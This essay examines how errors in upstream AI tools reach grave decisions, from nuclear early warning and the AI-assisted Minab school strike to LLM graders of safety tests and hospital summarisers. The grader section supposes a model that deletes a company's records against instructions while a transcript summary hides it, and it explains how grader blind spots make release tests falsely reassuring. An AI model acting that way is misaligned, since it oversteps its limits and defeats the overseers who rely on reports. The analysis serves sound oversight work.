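Whether AI helps therefore depends partly on where in the chain it is used. Suppose the satellites and the radars each falsely report a mass attack on one day in 1,000, independently of each other. Both will do so on the same day once in a million days. If AI programs cut each system's false reports to one day in 10,000, the two would coincide only once in 100 million days, provided the programs did not make the same mistakes.

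Now suppose that AI merges data from the same two sensors into a single assessment, and that on one day in 100,000 it reports an attack that neither sensor detected. Even an error this rare would give officers who see only the assessment a false warning on about 11 days in a million, compared with one before. The officers can avoid this if they still see each sensor's data separately, as they did in 1980.

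The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss. That could help analysts who have too much data to read. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) fear that AI will instead flood leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots.

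Agahi also points out that a program may detect a launch correctly but lack the political context to tell whether it is a threat. Satellites and radars can show that nobody has launched a missile, but not whether an adversary intends to, so an error in a summary of the adversary's intentions would be harder to catch than the errors of 1979 and 1980.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Nobody has publicly traced a false nuclear warning to AI. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because governments keep such events secret. For example, the public did not learn of a six-second false alarm on 28 May 1980 until 2012.

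The nearest known case comes from conventional war. On 28 February 2026, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also summarises a Bloomberg investigation, in which people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard site, and that the Maven Smart System, an AI-assisted targeting tool, included it among the recommended targets.

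The error in this account began in an old record, and Maven passed it on. Some staff put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, the sources said, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes, which leaves less opportunity for someone to notice that a building has become a school.

We can't tell whether the school would have been hit without Maven. An analyst working from the same records without AI might have chosen the same building. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but had not published its findings by 23 October. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision. Bloomberg's account does not contradict him, but a person's approval did not prevent the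 strike.

The US command responsible for the region has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A second program could catch such an error if it examined recent images of the building, but would probably repeat it if it used the same records.

### AI models that grade safety tests

AI companies face a similar problem when they decide whether a new model is safe to release. They test whether it helps with dangerous requests, such as how to make a weapon, and many publish the results in a system card. Tests can produce thousands of transcripts, too many for staff to read closely, so companies often use another language model to grade or summarise them. The grader is a tool upstream of the release decision.

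Suppose a company will release a model only if it gives dangerous help in fewer than 1% of its answers. The grader flags 0.8%, so the model appears to pass. But no grader is perfect. If s is the share of dangerous answers that the grader flags, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

true share of dangerous answers = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f)

If the grader flags 60% of dangerous answers and 0.1% of harmless ones, the true share of dangerous answers is (0.8% − 0.1%) ÷ (60% − 0.1%), or about 1.2%. The model should have failed, so the grader's error changed the result.

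To find s and f, the company needs people to grade some of the same answers. Reporting how often the people and the grader agree isn't enough, because if 1% of answers are dangerous, a grader that passed everything would agree with the people 99% of the time. The company has to test the grader on many answers that people have already found dangerous. If the grader catches 30 out of 50, the true value of s could be from about 46% to 72%. The model's share of dangerous answers could then be from just under 1% to 1.5%, so the company still wouldn't know whether the model had passed.

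A grader that does well on one kind of test may do badly on another, so the company needs to validate it on the kind of test it will grade. If the company uses the same grader for five tests, a blind spot in that grader can make all five results falsely reassuring.

Summaries of transcripts create a different risk, because a single event may matter more than the average. Suppose the model deletes a company's records against instructions in one of 10,000 transcripts, and the summary leaves this out. A person who reads 300 transcripts at random has a 3% chance of finding the deletion.

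There seems to be no public case in which a company released a dangerous model because an AI grader made a mistake. The concern rests on this arithmetic and on the errors that AI judges and summarisers make elsewhere. A release decision can also draw on evidence from human testers and outside evaluators, so one faulty grade may not change the decision.

A company also has more time than an officer facing a missile warning. It can keep the transcripts, have people regrade the answers when a result is close to the limit, and delay the release until they finish.

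## How to assess the risk of an upstream tool

A hospital has time to check an upstream tool before relying on it, just as an AI company has time to check a doubtful test result. The hospital also has the patients' files, which outsiders usually lack. It could assess a tool in seven steps.

1. List where the tool's output goes. Staff should follow a summary beyond its first reader, because a doctor may paste it into a referral letter, and a pharmacist may work from an allergy list drawn from it.
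2. Mark the decisions for which the output is the only source of a fact. A doctor can ask most patients about allergies, but not an unconscious one.
3. Measure errors by kind, against the original documents. To find omissions, a checker should read the file and write down the important facts before opening the summary, which would otherwise influence what the checker looks for.
4. Measure the miss rate by planting known errors of each kind in summaries that staff use in their normal work, with someone ready to correct any that staff miss.
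5. Look for shared sources and feedback loops. Two people who read the same summary are not independent checks on it.
6. Set the level of duty separately for each decision. The same summary might need no check before a routine meeting and a comparison with the file before a prescription.
7. Keep a trail from each output to its sources and readers, so that the hospital can warn people when it finds an error.

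Steps 2 and 4 resemble the impact and detection ratings that car makers give their software tools, but rely more on measurement and less on engineers' judgment.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital uses a program to summarise patient files 50,000 times a year. Checkers find errors in 4% of the summaries. They judge that 5% of these errors would change a treatment if nobody caught them, and doctors miss 40% of the planted errors. The hospital can therefore expect

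50,000 × 4% × 5% × 40% = 40 wrong decisions per year

The vendor then offers a version that links each statement to the passage it came from. If the links cut the miss rate to 15%, the number of wrong decisions falls to 15.

That may be too optimistic, because a summary cannot link to a fact it leaves out. Suppose 60 of the 100 pivotal errors are omissions, and the links help only with the other 40, which are false statements.

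| Kind of error | Pivotal errors per year | Missed without links | Missed with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 60 | 30 (50%) | 30 (50%) |
| False statements | 40 | 10 (25%) | 2 (5%) |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 32 |

The links now prevent 8 wrong decisions instead of 25. If the hospital had planted only false statements, it would have seen the miss rate fall from 25% to 5% and concluded that the links had solved most of the problem. To prevent more wrong decisions, it could ask the vendor to highlight important passages in the file that the summary left out.

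The hospital should also find out whether the program reads its own earlier summaries. If staff save each summary in the patient's file, an invented diagnosis in this year's summary becomes part of the source for next year's. A checker who compares the new summary with the file will find the diagnosis there and count it as correct. Labelling AI-written text in the file would let the program and the checker ignore it.

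### How uncertain the result is

The share of errors that are pivotal is the hardest number to measure, because pivotal errors are rare. If checkers compare 500 summaries with their files, they should find about 20 errors, only one of them pivotal. That suggests a share of 5%, but with so few errors the true share could be from about 1% to 24%. Over the whole year, the hospital could have between 20 and 560 pivotal errors.

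Step 2 makes the search more efficient. Suppose a fifth of the summaries are the only source of a fact used in a decision, and this group contains four-fifths of the pivotal errors. If the checkers draw all 500 summaries from this group, they should find about four pivotal errors instead of one. The estimate for the group is then about 30 to 200 pivotal errors a year. If doctors also missed 40 of 100 planted errors, the hospital can expect roughly 10 to 80 wrong decisions a year from these cases.

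This is still a wide range, but the hospital can choose between two versions of the program without knowing the total. If doctors miss 40 of 100 planted errors without links and 15 of 100 with them, the links probably lower the miss rate by 13 to 37 percentage points. The comparison doesn't depend on how many pivotal errors there are, but it assumes that the planted errors resemble the real ones.

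Checking 500 summaries at 20 minutes each would take 167 hours. Preparing and following up 100 planted errors at 15 minutes each would take another 25 hours. At €60 an hour, the whole test would cost about €11,500, or 23 cents for each summary the program writes in a year.

### Warning people after an error

Suppose the vendor changes the model behind the summariser, and six weeks later a pharmacist notices that it now leaves out allergies recorded only in scanned letters. The summariser has written about 5,800 summaries in that time. If the hospital has recorded which model version produced each summary and which documents it used, it can pick out the summaries based on scanned letters. If that is one summary in ten, staff need to recheck 580, which takes about 190 hours. Without those records, they would have to recheck all 5,800, which would take more than 1,900 hours.

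Doctors may have acted on the summaries or copied them into letters before the hospital corrects them, so the trail should also show who opened each summary, what they changed and where they sent it. Authors seldom correct reviews that used retracted trials, and doctors may likewise not return to a corrected record, so the hospital should contact them directly. The trail would also help a harmed patient show that a doctor had relied on a faulty summary.

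In its 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act, the European Commission expected users' documentation costs to be negligible, because users could mostly rely on logs the maker had built into the system. This is plausible for a summariser inside a hospital's record system. But if a doctor pastes a file into a public chatbot, the hospital has no log. Detailed logs also contain sensitive patient information, so the hospital has to restrict who can read them.

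### What existing guidance covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers several of these steps in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). NIST asks organisations to map the risks of every component of an AI system, including software and data from other companies, to monitor these components, and to plan for their failure. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) adds risks specific to tools that produce text or images, including invented content, excessive reliance on the output, and components whose origins a user can't trace. The profile recommends verifying the sources and citations in a tool's output before and during use.

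A hospital that followed NIST's guidance would examine its vendor carefully and consider who might be harmed. But NIST does not set an acceptable level of risk, and its advice on third parties mainly concerns what an organisation buys. The hospital would still have to work out where its own summaries go next and how often their errors change a treatment.

Developers' own documentation often gives little help. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, from the sharing site Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template unchanged. So only about 2% of all the cards had substantive information about risk. Developers who did describe risks focused on technical problems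 such as bias and paid little attention to harms that depend on how people use a model. Hugging Face hosts many experimental models, so a hospital's vendor may well provide more information. But a hospital can't learn from even a thorough model card how many errors its own doctors will miss.

Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, also object that existing risk documents describe the model but neglect its use. Their program takes a description of a use and a possible risk, then searches for published evidence for and against the claim that the risk applies. They tested it on 200 cases based on real incidents and 120 invented cases in which the risk did not apply. The results depended on how the claim was worded. When the program assessed the claim that the risk applied, it correctly flagged 196 of the 200 real cases and wrongly flagged 33 of the 120 invented ones. When it assessed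 the claim that the risk did not apply, it correctly flagged 177 and wrongly flagged 11.

Such a program could help a hospital list the ways a tool might fail, but it is less useful for ruling any of them out. In one case, the program rejected a known risk of inaccurate house-price predictions because it found papers describing accurate predictions. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that the most important risk may be one that has never occurred and nobody has written about.

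Oppla, a European platform for environmental knowledge, rates the risk of using AI in each phase of a decision as low, medium or high. It considers the risk lowest when AI explains, communicates or works as an "information synthesiser", and highest when AI influences how people frame the problem, what evidence they use, which values they apply or what they choose. A summariser can fit both descriptions, because it synthesises information but also determines what evidence a committee sees if the committee reads only the summary. The phase of the decision is a reasonable first guide to the risk, but the committee still needs to ask whether it has another source for the same facts.

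### Who should do what

The maker can measure the error rate before selling the tool. It should report omissions and false statements separately and say what kind and length of document it tested the tool on. It also controls the logs, source links and choice of model, so it should tell customers before changing the model. The hospital has to measure how many errors are pivotal and how many its staff miss.

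The AI Act's original design divided the work in a similar way. In the European Commission's assessment, makers of high-risk systems would test and document them and report risks, while users would monitor them and provide human oversight. According to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the Commission plans to issue further guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain.

The division is harder when one company builds its product on another's model. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, the study behind the Commission's cost figures, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) considered a manufacturer that uses an AI component from an upstream producer. They noted that the manufacturer might lack the training data or records and would have to prepare the documentation with the producer. They expected little benefit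 from certifying the component separately, so they left separate certification out of their estimates. But companies that sell summarisers often build them on someone else's language model, so passing information along the chain may cost more than the estimates suggest.

A small clinic may be unable to plant 100 errors by itself, but ten clinics with similar workloads could plant ten each and combine the results. If a chain that leads to a guideline has no provider, the guideline committee would have to do the user's part, starting by checking the sources behind its most important claims.

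### What compliance costs

Mills says the European Commission estimated a cost of €23,850 to €40,400 per system, but the Commission's own impact assessment puts the net cost to makers at €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop. Estimates vary mainly because they include different costs.

| What the estimate covers | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| A maker's duties on data, documentation and information for users | About €10,000 |
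| The same duties, minus work the maker would do anyway | €6,000–7,000 |
| Accuracy and robustness work, if the maker doesn't already do it | €10,733 |
| Human oversight, paid for by the user | €5,000–8,000 a year |
| A new quality-management system and the assessment of one product | €193,000–330,050, then €71,400 a year |

The last row, from Renda and colleagues, is for a company with 100 employees and no quality-management system, which is a set of documented and audited procedures for developing products. Such a company could pay about €401,000 in the first year.

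The Commission left this cost out of its estimate. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff called it "misleading" to include it, because most companies that make AI already have such a system. That may be true of medical-device makers, but a company whose summariser falls outside the medical-device rules is less likely to have one. If that company served one hospital, the first-year cost would be about €8 for each of the 50,000 summaries. If it served 100 hospitals of the same size, the cost would be about 8 cents per summary.

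Critics of the Act have also overstated its cost. According to CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the study, a think tank arrived at more than €30 billion by applying compliance costs to all AI investment. The main duties cover only high-risk systems, which Renda and colleagues assumed to be 10% of the total. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimates a total of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, plus the cost of verification. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) claimed that manufacturers subject to both the AI Act and older safety rules could each save up to €600,000 in the first year if they no longer had to satisfy both. DIGITALEUROPE is an industry lobby, and its figure is higher than the most expensive case in the table.

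Costs will also be higher if makers have to comply before technical standards exist. In a 2025 document, the European Commission estimates an increase of 34%, based on a survey of companies. This figure can be reproduced only by assuming that the 40% of respondents who gave no estimate expected no increase. The average among those who answered was about 57%. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) similarly criticises the Commission's estimates of savings as "overly simplistic and one-sided".

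The estimate for human oversight is the least realistic for a summariser. It is based on about a tenth of one employee's time, or 195 hours a year. For 50,000 summaries, that allows 14 seconds each, far too little to compare a summary with a file. But it would be enough for the hospital's yearly test of 500 summaries and 100 planted errors, which took 192 hours. The estimated cost of those hours may still be too low, since Renda and colleagues assumed a wage of €32 an hour, which most experts at their workshop considered too low.

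The European Commission estimated that registering an exempt tool in the EU database takes 2.5 hours of work, or about €100 per company, when it proposed to abolish the requirement. At that price, the register is worth keeping even if it only helps researchers choose which exempt tools to test.

### Where to stop

If every tool that contributes to a grave decision needed this assessment, a hospital would never finish. It can avoid this by comparing the cost of an assessment with the harm it would prevent. Let C be the yearly cost of assessing a tool and acting on the results, r the share of wrong decisions this would prevent, and H the average harm of a wrong decision, expressed in money. The assessment is worthwhile if

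wrong decisions per year > C ÷ (r × H)

Suppose C is €20,000, r is 20% and H is €20,000. The cut-off is then five wrong decisions a year. Even the low estimate for the summariser, 10 a year, is above the cut-off, so the hospital can decide to act without narrowing the range further.

Only two in every thousand of the spelling checker's errors lead to a wrong treatment. If it makes 300 errors a year in the hospital's files, it causes about 0.6 wrong treatments a year, well below the cut-off. The hospital can also ignore the tools that feed the checker, unless their errors reach doctors by another route. The 300 errors already include any that those tools pass through the checker, provided the hospital compared the checker's output with the truth and not just with its input.

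The maker may need to test the spelling checker even though no single hospital needs to. If 100 similar hospitals use the checker, it causes 60 wrong treatments a year. Even if thorough testing costs the maker €200,000 a year, the cut-off is 50 wrong treatments a year, so the maker should test it.

Such a rule would be hard to put into law because companies would have a reason to underestimate these numbers. The European Commission considered letting makers assess their own risk against general criteria. It accepted that this might catch dangerous uses a fixed list would miss, but rejected the idea because companies would face more uncertainty and higher costs. A fixed list is the better basis for fines, but a hospital deciding what to test doesn't need that kind of certainty and can use the cut-off for tools the list leaves out.

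The cut-off would still miss some serious risks. Twenty tools that each cause 0.6 wrong treatments cause 12 between them, yet none would qualify for an assessment. The hospital should also add up the small contributions to each important decision. The cut-off also doesn't account for who bears the harm, so a scheduling tool that causes little waiting overall could go unassessed even if Black patients do most of that waiting.

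The calculation works worst for rare catastrophes. Nobody can reliably estimate how many nuclear wars a year faulty intelligence summaries would cause, and any value for H would be a guess. For such decisions, it is safer to skip the calculation and assess every tool that supplies a fact nobody can confirm elsewhere.

The estimates also go out of date, so the hospital should repeat the assessment whenever it changes a tool or the way people work with it. The hospital can't assess a tool that staff use without telling managers, as happened with Copilot at West Midlands Police. To make a complete list in step 1, managers have to ask staff which tools they use, and staff need to be able to answer without fear of punishment.
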